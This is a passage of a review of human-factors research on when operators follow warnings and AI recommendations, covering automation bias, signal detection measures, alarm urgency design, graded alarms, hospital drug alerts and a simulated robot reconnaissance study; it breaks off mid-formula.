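# Warning urgency, mission context and operators' compliance with AI recommendations

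## What compliance is, and when a warning should be followed

Automated systems in cockpits, hospitals, chemical plants and military command posts warn people of danger or advise them what to do. The person responsible for the task, the operator, usually makes the final decision. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, compliance means that the operator does what a warning or recommendation advises. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on alarms triggered by a simple sensor or a script, while newer studies use the output of AI models. In both, compliance depends on the quality of the advice, but also on how urgent the warning sounds, what it says, the mission in which it arrives, and how much the operator distrusts the system.

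*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2004) uses a deliberately simple example: a pilot whose cockpit has a warning light for ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. When the light comes on, the pilot can comply by switching on the heating that melts the ice, verify the warning by looking at other instruments before deciding, reject it as false, or ignore it without judging whether it is true. Someone who watches only the heating switch cannot tell a rejected warning from an ignored one, or whether a pilot who complied had checked first.

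### Compliance and reliance

A pilot who takes no precaution against ice because the warning light is off is also using the system. Meyer calls this reliance, as distinct from compliance. His earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had hinted that trust in a warning system has these two dimensions.

A false alarm, which is a warning when there is no danger, gives the operator a reason to comply less, while a miss, which is a danger the system doesn't warn about, gives a reason to rely less. In Meyer's analysis, an ideal operator's compliance depends only on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true. The ideal operator's reliance depends only on the negative predictive value, the share of cases without a warning that are safe.

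People achieve this separation only partly. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred grids of nine digits for the digit 3, which stood for a threat. Two seconds before each grid, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared. When the researchers held the red cues at 90% correct and varied the green ones between 75% and 95%, compliance with the red cues did not measurably change. Then they held the green cues at 90% and varied the red. Students whose red cues were right only 75% of the time showed no sign of relying on the green cues, although these were as accurate as the other group's. False alarms therefore reduced reliance on the green cues, which they should not have affected. The finding that compliance did not change comes from comparing two groups of about fifteen, so the study could have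 missed a modest effect.

### Trust is an answer, compliance is an act

Trust and distrust are attitudes, and researchers measure them by asking. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, put one question to 80 students: how much did they trust the system they had worked with, from "not at all" to "very much" on a five-point scale? They computed compliance from what the students did. The method comes from signal detection theory, which models a person looking for a signal in noise as someone with a cut-off: evidence above it gets a "yes", evidence below it a "no". The cut-off, c, follows from the person's hits and false alarms:

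c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Compliance is then the distance by which a red cue lowers the cut-off:

compliance = c (working alone) − c (after a red cue)

A value of zero means that the cue changed nothing. Comparing the operator's decisions with those made alone is useful because a plain count of accepted recommendations includes decisions that the operator would have made anyway. A plain count also doesn't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. An operator who accepts 90% of the recommendations of a system that is right 90% of the time may have caught every mistake, or may have accepted nine in ten recommendations at random.

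Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed the literature and concluded that a person's level of trust in a system cannot be used to predict what that person will do with it. They found operators who reported high trust but then chose to run the process by hand, and others who reported low trust but still used a poor system, particularly under a high workload.

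*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research project for NASA, describes a case of the second sort. Eighty undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer, and half of them had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. The aid's prompts were right 94% of the time, though the students guessed about 82%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six prompts that the gauges contradicted.

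The gap was wider still among professional pilots, according to *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account in Aviation Today. Before a simulated flight, researchers reminded the pilots that five other signs of an engine fire were available. When a false fire message appeared on the display, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. Memory may explain some of this. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that pilots describing their decisions were apt to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. If so, even a careful interview about why an operator complied is weak evidence of how the operator decided.

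Automation bias is the usual name for what went wrong in these cockpits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term broadly for people's tendency to rely too much on AI systems. It is more useful here to define it narrowly, as the tendency to favour a system's advice over contrary information, even when the advice is wrong. The bias persists with newer tools, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found it stronger under time pressure.

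Skitka divides the resulting errors into omissions, where the operator overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commissions, where the operator follows a wrong directive. Her definition of a commission covers both people who saw the contrary reading and sided with the aid and people who never looked, though these are rather different failings. Never looking may even be sensible if the aid is nearly always right and checking takes a lot of time or effort. The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without one, but they responded correctly more often over all 100 events (88.67 against 83.68). We can call an act of compliance a mistake of judgement, rather than bad luck, only if we know how often the warnings are true and how much time or effort checking would have taken.

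### How often a warning is true

The positive predictive value follows from the base rate (how often the danger occurs at all), the hit rate (the share of dangers that set off a warning) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases that set one off). *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In the terms used here:

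positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The formula divides true warnings by all warnings. Suppose danger is present in 2% of cases, and the system gives a warning in 95% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are dangerous, and 19 of these set off a warning. The other 980 are safe, and 98 of them set one off too. The operator sees 117 warnings, of which 19, or 16%, are true.

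This detector looks bad to the operator only because danger is rare. If 20% of cases were dangerous, 70% of its warnings would be true, but if only 0.2% were dangerous, fewer than 2% would be. Designers reduce the share of true warnings further when they set the alarm threshold low to miss as little as possible, which Wiczorek and Meyer describe as common to almost all safety-related workplaces. An operator who says that most of the alarms are false may be accurately describing the effect of a low base rate.

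### When to act and when to check

A warning that is probably false can still be worth obeying. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the warning. Let C_FA be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and C_miss the cost of doing nothing when there is one. Acting costs C_FA whenever the warning is false, so (1 − p) × C_FA on average. Ignoring costs p × C_miss on average. Acting is cheaper when

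(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a missed danger does 50 units of harm and a needless action does 5, the operator should act when the probability of danger is above 5/55, or about 9%. The warnings in the example are true 16% of the time, so the operator should act on them even though about five out of six are false.

The operator can now check the warning before acting. We assume that a check always gives the right answer and incurs a loss of 1, and that the delay does further damage if the danger is real. The table gives the loss from each response to one warning, counting timely action in a real danger as zero.

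| Response | Cost if the danger is real (19 of 117) | Cost if it is not (98 of 117) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply at once | 0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Ignore or reject | 50 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Verify, when delay loses 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Verify, when delay loses 40 | 41 | 1 | 7.5 |

Verifying a warning is clearly best when there is time to spare. When delay loses a lot, complying at once is best, and verifying is hardly better than doing nothing. The best choice changes from verifying to complying at the point where delay in a real danger loses about 20.

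*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a well-known medical version of this reasoning. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A physician should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. With a delay loss of 5, the corresponding thresholds for the probability of danger after a warning are 2.2% and 40%. The same detector with the same losses therefore calls for a different response in each of the three places above. The operator should ignore the warning where danger is present in 0.2% of cases, verify it where the figure is 2%, and comply without checking where it is 20%. As the loss from delay grows, the range in which checking is worthwhile narrows from both sides, and in this example it disappears once the loss is 39 or more.

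This treats the operator as having no view of the situation except through the system or the check. Most operators do see something for themselves. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out how such an operator should combine the two sources. The operator acts if the evidence of his or her own eyes favours danger by more than a certain ratio, which they call β:

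β = (cost of a needless action / cost of a missed danger) × (1 − p) / p

With the example's numbers, β is 4.9 for an operator with no warning system, about 0.5 after a warning, and 88 when a system is present but silent. A warning should therefore greatly reduce the evidence an operator needs before acting, but the operator is still right to reject it if what he or she can see favours safety by about two to one or more. The formula assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the system's, so it would mislead an operator who reads the same faulty sensor on a second display.

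Advice can also change how much people look for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies decision-makers who receive AI advice and then choose how much costly information to gather on their own. It shows that advice can make the final decision worse by changing how much they gather. The table leaves this effect out because it assumes a perfect check that the operator always completes.

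### Urgent situations and urgent sounds

The warning has the same 16% probability of being true in both "verify" rows of the table. The rows differ only in how much harm waiting would do, and that difference is enough to change the best response from verifying to complying. An operator who checks warnings when things are calm and follows them unchecked in an emergency may therefore be making no mistake. Higher compliance under real time pressure is not, by itself, evidence of automation bias.

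Making a warning seem more urgent, with a louder tone or a red banner, doesn't change p or the consequences of complying or not complying. It justifies a different response only if the system reserves it for warnings that are more likely to be true or that leave less time, as graded alarms try to do, and the operator has reason to know this. If every warning gets the harsher sound, the sound carries no information about the danger. It may still help a busy operator notice the warning, but it doesn't give them a better reason to comply.

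Suppose that, in the example where delay loses only 5, a harsher tone raises compliance from 50% of warnings to 80%, for true and false warnings alike. Whether this helps depends on what the operator used to do with the other half. If the operator used to ignore those warnings, the average loss falls from 6.2 to 5.0. If the operator used to verify them, it rises from 3.0 to 3.7, because complying loses more on average than verifying. In both cases, compliance rises by 30 points and the share of complied-with warnings that are true stays at 16%. An experiment that reports only faster responses or more compliance cannot distinguish the helpful change from the harmful one.

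### Whether people decide this way

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) tested this question directly in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* Their 56 participants worked in a computer simulation of a chemical plant, ordering chemicals while monitoring containers of finished product that passed at a rate of 7.5 a minute. A red light meant that the system judged a container faulty, and the participant could click "repair" or leave it, but could not check whether the alarm was true. Each participant worked with one of five systems, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. A practice block of 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, let them learn how good their system was.

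A correct decision on a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Because the stakes were equal, the threshold formula gives a break-even probability of 50%, or slightly above, since each click takes time from the ordering task. Someone trying to maximize points should therefore repair after every alarm in the 70% and 90% groups and after none in the 10% and 30% groups.

In the upper groups people came close to this and responded to more than 90% of alarms. In the lower groups the response rate roughly matched how often participants believed the alarms to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Matching is a poor strategy, because a person who answers 30% of alarms at random when 30% are true will be right 58% of the time, while a person who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey read their results as support for rational consideration: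 above some internal criterion people respond to nearly everything, and below it they turn to the other task. That seems right for the reliable systems but too generous for the unreliable ones. Individual participants may not have been matching, however, because the figures are averages over groups of ten to twelve. A group would also average 30% if three people in ten answered every alarm and the rest answered none.

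To vary how often the alarms were true, the researchers kept the detector the same and changed the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 80%. In the 90% group, the detector's stated hit and false-alarm rates imply that more than half the containers were faulty even under a green light. Some of that group's high compliance may therefore have come from knowing that most containers were faulty, rather than from trust in the alarm. This makes no difference to the threshold formula, where only the probability of a fault counts, but it matters to anyone using the response rate to measure how people regard the system.

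The participants also rated their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. Trust was lowest for the system whose alarms were true half the time, and higher for systems whose alarms were true either more often or less often, even when they were nearly always false. If trust drove compliance, the two should have risen together. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people took the question to be about predictability, and an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is predictable. The response rate correlated at 0.65 with perceived reliability and at 0.35 with trust, and a mediation analysis found no sign that perceived reliability affected the response rate through trust. This is decent evidence that a single trust rating is a poor substitute for measuring compliance, but much weaker evidence that trust plays no part, because the study had 56 participants, one trust question, and a task in which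 nobody could check the information behind an alarm.

Other experiments suggest that people generally adjust to what a system tells them in the right direction, but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite a long series of such findings, known as "sluggish beta" after the ratio in their formula. The students who searched for the digit 3 are an example. In signal detection theory, a number called d′ measures how well someone separates signals from noise, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. In the two groups with the more accurate cues, students using the cues reached a d′ of 2.39 by the last block. They would have scored 3.03 if they had obeyed the cue every time without looking at the picture.

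How much performance suffers when an operator trusts warnings too much or too little depends on whether the operator or the system is the better detector. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and a system who each score 1 for detection can reach about 1.3 together if the person weighs the warnings perfectly. Under the same condition, a person who scores 1 and a system that scores 2 can reach only 2.06. In the second pair, the person's judgement adds almost nothing, and distrusting the system too much can make the pair a good deal worse. When the system is weaker than the operator, the risk is too much trust, which can pull the pair below what the operator would have managed alone.

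Checking the warning is the recommended response in the table when there is time, but none of these laboratory tasks let people do it. Drnec and colleagues report that when operators can check, frequent false alarms tend to make them verify warnings before responding, which takes time and attention. That is a sound reaction to a warning that is true one time in six, provided that the response can safely be delayed.

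## How the signalled urgency of a warning changes the response

Operators often have to judge from the warning itself whether a response can safely wait. Designers try to convey urgency through the warning's sound, colour or wording, so that people know how quickly to act before they have worked out what is wrong. Signalled urgency is how urgent these features make a warning seem, regardless of how urgent the situation is. Researchers have measured its effects in several ways that are easy to confuse: asking people how urgent a sound seems, timing how quickly they press a button, and counting how often they respond and how often responding is correct.

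### What makes a warning seem urgent

Most of the research concerns sound. *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1989) describes how a designer builds a modern warning. The designer starts with a pulse, a single sound lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, and combines several pulses, at chosen pitches and intervals, into a burst of one or two seconds. Several bursts separated by silences make the complete warning. The designer can change the urgency at any of these steps, for example by raising the pitch or shortening the gaps between pulses.

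To find out how much urgency each change adds, Hellier and Edworthy played bursts to twelve psychology students. The students rated each one from 0, the least urgent sound they could imagine, to 100, the most urgent. Their average ratings fitted Stevens's power law, a general rule relating physical quantities to sensations:

S = k × O^m

Here S is the perceived urgency, O is the physical quantity (such as the number of repetitions), and k and m are constants estimated from the ratings. If the exponent m is below 1, doubling the quantity less than doubles the perceived urgency. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

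| What the designer increases | Exponent m | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to double perceived urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repetitions | 0.69 | urgency × 1.6 | × 2.7 |
| Speed | 0.61 | urgency × 1.5 | × 3.1 |
| Length | 0.49 | urgency × 1.4 | × 4.1 |

For repetitions, k was 22.13, so the fitted rating rises from 22 for a pair of tones played once to 76 for the same pair played six times. Length has the weakest effect, which is convenient because a long warning takes time the operator may not have. The curves account for at least 99% of the variation among the seven averages in each experiment, but this is little indication of how much individual listeners differ.

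Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, applied the same law to speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity, which is how far a sound's overtones depart from whole-number multiples of its base pitch. They used the law's exponents to calculate equal steps of urgency for three of these features, combined the steps into new sounds, and predicted how listeners would rank them by urgency. The predictions closely matched the listeners' rankings. Even with the steps equalized, some features contributed more to urgency than others. Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008) review this work in *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times* and identify speed as the most efficient way to convey urgency.

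It is less clear why a faster sound seems more urgent. Hellier (1991), in *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, suggested that it depends partly on how long the sound seems to last. Speeding up a warning made it seem longer, but another change that raised urgency made it seem shorter, so perceived duration can't be the whole explanation.

Words can convey urgency too. In *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, Hellier, Weedon and colleagues had people rate the words "Deadly", "Danger", "Warning", "Caution" and "Note", spoken by a computer at different speeds. Control rooms have long used green, yellow and red lights. For medical devices, the international standard IEC 60601-1-8 links sounds to priority levels. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* describes the standard's high-priority signal as two blocks of five 50-millisecond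 pulses in a fast, uneven rhythm. The medium-priority signal uses slower pulses of 155 milliseconds.

Such schemes are meant to make a warning seem more urgent when the situation is more urgent, which Hellier and Edworthy call urgency mapping in *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*. Warnings in use have often fallen short of this. *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, noted a serious mismatch in some workplaces between how urgent warnings seemed and how urgent the situations were.

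Experience also affects how urgent an alarm seems. Suied and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Guillaume and colleagues in which some real alarms, recorded in military aircraft, did not follow the predicted order of urgency. The likely reason is that operators had learned what those alarms meant. A pilot who has learned that a soft chime means fire, for example, will probably find the chime urgent. The exponents therefore describe unfamiliar sounds best.

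### Urgency and speed

People may respond only slightly faster to a sound they rate as more urgent. Suied and colleagues compared two sequences of identical beeps, one with a new beep every 100 milliseconds and the other every 300. Thirteen people pressed the space bar as soon as they heard either sequence, while they tracked a moving target with a mouse or watched the computer track it. Afterwards they rated the fast sequence 0.7 and the slow one 0.2, on a scale from 0 (not urgent) to 1 (very urgent). The fast sequence shortened their reaction time by only 10 milliseconds on average, from 406 to 396 while tracking and from 307 to 297 while watching.

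In the study, which the carmaker Renault supported, people responded about 10 milliseconds sooner to the faster beeps. For a driver at 100 kilometres an hour, that is about 28 centimetres of road. Having to track the target slowed people by about 100 milliseconds. Suied and colleagues argue that the gain from faster beeps would be larger in a real emergency, because it seemed to grow with the demands of the task. After they removed outlying responses, the gain was 15 milliseconds while tracking and 6 while watching, and that 9-millisecond difference is a weak basis for predicting the gain in an emergency.

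The gain also probably did not come from a feeling of urgency. The fast sequence was slightly louder, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the loudness equalized, and a gain of 6 to 9 milliseconds remained. They suggest that the brain samples a sound repeatedly, so more beeps in the same time give it more chances to detect one. If so, people would respond faster even to a sequence they did not find urgent. Their third experiment also suggests that a sound can improve responses without seeming more urgent. Listeners rated an irregular rhythm no more urgent than a regular one, but it produced fewer outlying responses (80 against 118), which usually reflect lapses of attention.

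Earlier experiments had already found that making a warning seem more urgent does not always make people react faster. According to Suied and colleagues, Burt and colleagues (1995) varied pitch and harmonics, which change how urgent a sound seems, and found no significant difference in reaction time. Haas and Casali (1995) found that people generally reacted faster to sounds they rated as more urgent, but shortening the gap between pulses raised the ratings without shortening reaction times. Each pulse lasted 350 milliseconds and people reacted after about 450, too early to have heard the rhythm. The rhythm could still affect what an operator decides to do next, but these experiments did not measure that.

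A more conspicuous signal can even slow people down, as the title of *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* indicates. In one of the paper's experiments, with 20 participants, the loudness of an alert tone affected how quickly people's eyes settled on a target, but its duration, from 25 to 800 milliseconds, made no measurable difference. Making an alert louder and making it longer can therefore affect behaviour differently, even if a designer sees both as ways to add urgency.

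In the experiments by Suied and colleagues, participants pressed the same key for every sound. They had no false alarms to reject or advice to weigh, so the results show only how fast they reacted. Someone who reacts 10 milliseconds sooner to a cockpit warning may still decide to ignore it.

### Urgency and the decision to respond

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students perform demanding computer tasks while alarms went off, which gave them a reason not to respond. Of the alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true, and they came at three levels of urgency. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), which apparently reports on the same students, describes the signals as a green, yellow or red light accompanied by a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from civilian cockpits.

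About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, much as groups did with the less reliable systems in Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant. The rest used an all-or-none strategy. Urgency had statistically significant effects on how often, how quickly and how accurately the students responded, but Bliss calls these effects modest.

This is better evidence that urgency can affect compliance than the reaction-time studies are, because the students were free to ignore an alarm. It also suggests that urgency matters less than whether the alarms are usually true. However, the light and the sound changed together, so it is unclear which of them had the effect.

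Bliss uses "urgency" and "criticality" for the same variable, which makes it hard to judge whether the students were reacting sensibly. Responding more readily to a red alarm would have been justified if it meant a more damaging fault, but not if it only looked and sounded worse. Pilots face the same ambiguity in real cockpits when they don't know what the manufacturer meant by red.

### Warnings graded by certainty

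A red light can mean either that a danger is more urgent or that the system has stronger evidence of it. A collision warning that grows louder as the gap to the next car closes indicates how much time is left. A likelihood alarm indicates how probable the danger is, but not how soon it will do harm. It gives a "warning" when the evidence passes a lower threshold and an "alarm" when it passes a higher one.

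Researchers sometimes conflate certainty and urgency. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) describe grading by certainty as a kind of urgency mapping, reasoning that a reading far above the threshold indicates a more hazardous condition. That may be right for an overheating engine, since a very high temperature makes a fault both more certain and more urgent. But a faint trace of smoke in an aircraft cabin is both uncertain and urgent, and a system that reserves its urgent signal for certain cases would encourage the crew to wait.

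Grading warnings by certainty can reduce both losses and the number of checks. In the previous section's example, the detector gave 117 warnings, of which 19 were true. Where delay did little harm, the best policy was to check them all, at an average loss of 1.8. Suppose a second threshold now picks out 20 of these as alarms, 13 of them true, and leaves the other 97 as warnings, 6 of them true. The alarms are true 65% of the time, so the operator should comply with them at once. The operator should still check the warnings, which are true 6% of the time. The average loss falls to 1.4, and the operator makes 20 fewer checks.

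Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that people respond to such grades in much this way. In their simulated chemical plant, 60 new participants again ordered chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers. Some had a binary system, which showed a red alarm for each of the 68 suspicious containers in a block of 100. The others had a likelihood system that flagged the same number but showed a red alarm for only 16, 14 of them true alarms. For the other 52, it showed an amber warning that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". Half of each group could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

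| Response | Binary system, all alarms | Likelihood system, red alarms | Likelihood system, amber warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, when no check was possible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Complied at once, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, when a check was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants could not check the signals, they complied with 47% of the graded system's red and amber signals combined, compared with 67% of the binary system's. They still made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system, because they complied with almost all the signals that were very likely to be true and with fewer of the doubtful ones. The compliance rate alone would therefore have been a misleading way to compare the two systems.

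When participants could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded system left people more time and attention for their other work. They also completed more orders with it, whether or not they could check. Some of this depends on the laboratory conditions. The check was quick and always right, and a practice block had taught participants how far to trust each colour. Operators who have never been told what amber means would have less basis for judging how far to trust it.

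People with the graded system trusted it more overall. But among those who could check the warnings, trust in the graded system fell during the session while trust in the binary one rose slightly, even though the binary group complied immediately with only 1% of its alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with the graded system lost some trust because they mostly checked the amber warnings, which were true less often than the binary system's alarms.

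Clark and Bustamante found a similar benefit among 40 students in a simple flight simulation, but only when malfunctions were rare (a probability of 10%). The students kept an aircraft level and managed its fuel while an engine-monitoring system gave alarms that were either all alike or graded by certainty. In that condition, grading raised the students' accuracy in responding to alarms from 0.51 to 0.77, while their general tendency to respond hardly changed, from 0.41 to 0.43.

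When malfunctions were common (90%), accuracy was 0.50 with either system. The students responded to practically every alarm (their tendency to respond was at its maximum of 1.00), so the grades made no difference. "Responding" meant acknowledging an alarm, which opened a display with more information about the engines, so it counts as verification rather than compliance. The experiment shows that grading can help people decide what to check, but not that they then take the right action.

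A certainty grade can help people tell true warnings from false ones because it adds information about whether the danger is real. An urgency grade unrelated to whether the warning is true can't do this, and neither could the harsher tone in the previous section's example.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software provides a large field test of graded warnings. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact dangerously with another one the patient is taking, the software displays an alert. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or can override it. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions, only one of which tiered its alerts by severity.

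Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 34% at the other, according to the summary of the study in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*. At the hospital with tiered alerts, the most severe ones were hard stops, which means the software blocked the order. We therefore can't tell from the 100% figure whether the alerts persuaded the doctors.

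The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% at the other. However, the records come from only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. Acceptance also doesn't show that the alert was right for the patient. A doctor who had already judged that the benefit outweighed the risk of the interaction could be correct to override the alert.

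Severity made less difference in electronic prescribing. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, describes a study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before. Prior use is often relevant, since a patient who has tolerated a drug combination for months is probably at lower risk than one who is starting it.

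Overrides remain common in more recent data. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them, but often said they would still follow the advice. The most common reasons they gave were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33% of overrides) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27%).

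If the doctors did what they said, about 60% of the overrides, or 55% of all the alerts, led to at least some of the recommended precautions. The software recorded these as overrides because the doctor kept the prescription, so an override rate on its own is a poor measure of how many warnings doctors ignore. But choosing a reason may be the quickest way to close the window, so both percentages could be much lower in practice. Researchers would have to check whether the monitoring and dose changes took place.

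### When every warning is urgent

If urgent warnings get more attention, anyone responsible for a warning has a reason to make it urgent. The obvious objection to signalling urgency is that the signal will lose its effect with overuse, because operators who hear the top-priority sound all day learn that it usually doesn't require immediate action. This can happen even if every warning reports a real fault, whereas the cry-wolf effect reduces compliance through repeated false alarms.

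Industrial plants ran into this problem when digital control systems replaced panels of lights. Each alarm on a panel took up space and needed its own wiring, so adding one sometimes meant giving up another. Digital alarms cost almost nothing, and installers routinely set them at 20% and 80% of every variable's operating range. The discipline of alarm management developed to deal with the results.

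The process industries aim to limit how many alarms get the top priority. The usual target, found in the British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. A plant with 200 alarms a day would then have about 10 high-priority alarms. If engineers raised all 30 medium-priority alarms to high, operators would hear 40 high-priority alarms a day, and only 10 of them would need the fastest response. Operators would then be right to treat the high-priority sound as less urgent than before.

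The 5% limit is a rule of thumb from engineering practice, not an experimentally established point at which compliance collapses. It also limits only the share of alarms that are high priority, not their number. If a serious upset sets off 600 alarms in an hour, 5% is 30, or one high-priority alarm every two minutes, which may be more than one person can deal with.

In Wiczorek and Manzey's graded system, 16 of the 68 signals (24%) were red alarms, far above the target. People who could not check the alarms still complied with 99% of the red ones. Fourteen of the 16 were true, and the amber warnings covered most of the doubtful cases. A session of about 15 minutes can't show what would happen over months, but the result suggests that people will still respond to a fairly common urgent signal if it is nearly always justified. Limiting how often the top priority is used, without checking how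 often it is justified, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Hospitals could borrow from this practice. Pruitt, Bocknek and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Healthcare Alarm Design and Use*, collected 356 guidelines on alarms from the car, aviation and nuclear industries and judged 92% of them relevant to health care. Their topics include prioritization, urgency and alarm reduction. Even a low-priority alert takes time to read and dismiss, so removing needless alerts saves time that a better priority scheme would not.

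### Urgency in AI recommendations

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how urgent an AI adviser's recommendation seemed and measured whether operators followed it. None appears to have varied both urgency and mission type. The best available evidence still comes from studies of alarms and prescribing alerts, and most of it is more than ten years old.

Findings on hospital alarms may not carry over directly to an AI adviser that writes its recommendations in ordinary language. A hospital alarm has a small set of sounds, and staff can learn what each one means. An AI adviser can convey urgency through many different phrases, and no standard fixes how "act immediately" differs from "act as soon as possible". Its wording may also combine urgency and certainty, which alarm researchers have tried to grade separately. An operator who reads "you must divert now" could take it to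 mean that little time is left, that the system is very sure, or both.

A useful experiment would give operators the same recommendations in calm and urgent wording, during a routine mission and a dangerous one. Some recommendations would be wrong, and operators would have a way to check them. If urgent wording raised compliance with right and wrong advice equally, but only in the dangerous mission, tests in routine conditions would miss the problem. Bliss's results suggest that the AI's past accuracy would matter more than the urgency of its wording, but his students received only a light and a sound, with no explanation of why they should act.

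## What the recommendation says: danger or safety, and with what reasons

Two messages can sound equally urgent and still call for different responses, because one advises a precaution and the other advises going without it. An operator who follows a mistaken "danger, take precautions" usually loses time, but one who follows a mistaken "safe, proceed" may get hurt, as may a pilot who relies on a warning light that has failed to come on. The consequences also differ when the precaution itself does harm, as when a system advises a soldier to kill.

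In the first section's example, acting was worthwhile above a 9% probability of danger. An operator in that situation with no time to check should follow "danger" messages even if only one in ten is true, but "safe" messages only if more than 91% are true. If 90% of "safe" messages are true, the probability of danger is still 10%, so it is better to take the precaution.

### A robot that scouts buildings

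Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, built this asymmetry into a simulated reconnaissance task. On each of three missions, participants searched eight buildings in a foreign town. A robot scanned each building first, using a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, and reported the building as safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

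Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe. About 17% of its assessments were wrong, all of them "safe" messages, so at least one "safe" message in six was wrong.

At that error rate, wearing the gear despite a "safe" message was worth the minute it took if starting again would take more than about six minutes. Many participants may therefore have had good reason to wear it everywhere, but the researchers counted wearing it in a safe building as an incorrect decision. They also did not report compliance with "safe" and "danger" messages separately, so the study can't show whether people were warier of "safe" messages, as they should have been.

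### What the robot's reasons changed

The robot chose its recommendations with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the state of the world is uncertain. It combined its sensor readings into a probability of danger, then weighed its teammate's safety against lost time. The researchers turned parts of this calculation into sentences that the robot added to its assessment.

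A companion paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), compares four kinds of message among 202 online workers. Some received only the robot's assessment. Others also received the readings of two sensors, the readings of all three, or the robot's confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

The table shows the results for the faulty robot. Wang and colleagues report the middle two columns. The last two are estimates from those averages. Participants had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation made the correct decision. If e is the share of recommendations that were wrong, then

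compliance with wrong advice = ½ + (overall compliance − correct decisions) / 2e

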